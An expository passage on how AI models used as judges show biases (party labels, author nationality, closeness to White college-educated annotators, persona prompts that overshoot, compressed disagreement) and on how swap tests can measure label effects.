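Political Consistency Training needed no human labels, which saves money, but its result depends on an AI's judgement. The swap test shows that AI judges can have party biases too. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's 200 statements about immigration to four models from OpenAI and Meta, showing each statement with every party label and with no label. The models rated statements more positively under the Greens' label and more negatively under the radical-right Freedom Party's. A reanalysis of the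 human coders' data found that their ratings shifted in the same directions, so the odd sentence about the radical right in the original abstract was probably a wording error.

The models also reacted to the labels of the two centrist parties, which had not affected the human coders. For a statement of middling tone, the Greens' label raised the chance of a positive rating by about 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for the people. Averaged over all the statements, the increase for the models was only 14 points, because many statements are too clear for a label to change the rating. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

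Nationality can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on subjects such as lockdowns and Taiwan. When no source was given, their average agreement was above 90%. All four agreed less when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the largest average drop, about 6 points. It rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason for the lower rating was that a Chinese author should support Beijing's position. Hiding the source would have removed this target effect.

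An AI judge's ratings are closer to some people's than to others', even when it is given no labels. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with 971 human annotators who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. The models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and matched men's and women's about equally well. On average, the models tuned to follow instructions matched White annotators better than Black ones by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale.

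Telling a judge model to answer as a member of a group doesn't reliably help. When the tuned models answered as a Black annotator, their ratings moved further from Black annotators' real ratings, especially for offensiveness. Black annotators had rated comments as 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, yet answering as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Base models given the same profiles moved closer to every group, so the later tuning may be responsible. Such tuning often includes human feedback, but the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the other steps. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that these prompts can't substitute for recruiting annotators from the groups concerned.

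AI judges can also make bias harder to notice. They tend to agree with each other more than people do, which looks like reliability but may erase informative disagreement (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). A developer who sees human annotators split 55 to 45 learns that the question is contested, but would miss this if ten AI judges with the same slant all agreed. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), all the models tested on political stances softened strong judgements towards neutral labels, so a dataset they had labelled would seem more neutral than its texts are. AI labels can also exaggerate. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) studied how the sentiment of a news article affects the ideology that readers see in it. Labels from AI models regularly exaggerated this effect compared with labels from human experts, and fine-tuning on the experts' labels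 often brought it back towards the human level.

The main advantage of AI judges is that developers can test them thoroughly. A person who has judged a $3 offer from a Democrat may remember it when judging the same offer from a Republican, but a model can judge each version without any memory of the others. A developer can therefore test every item with every label, measure the gap for each item, and either hide the label or average the results across versions. That would deal with biases that depend on the label, but the model's judgments would still resemble those of White college graduates. The developer would still need ratings from people in other groups to find out how much that matters.
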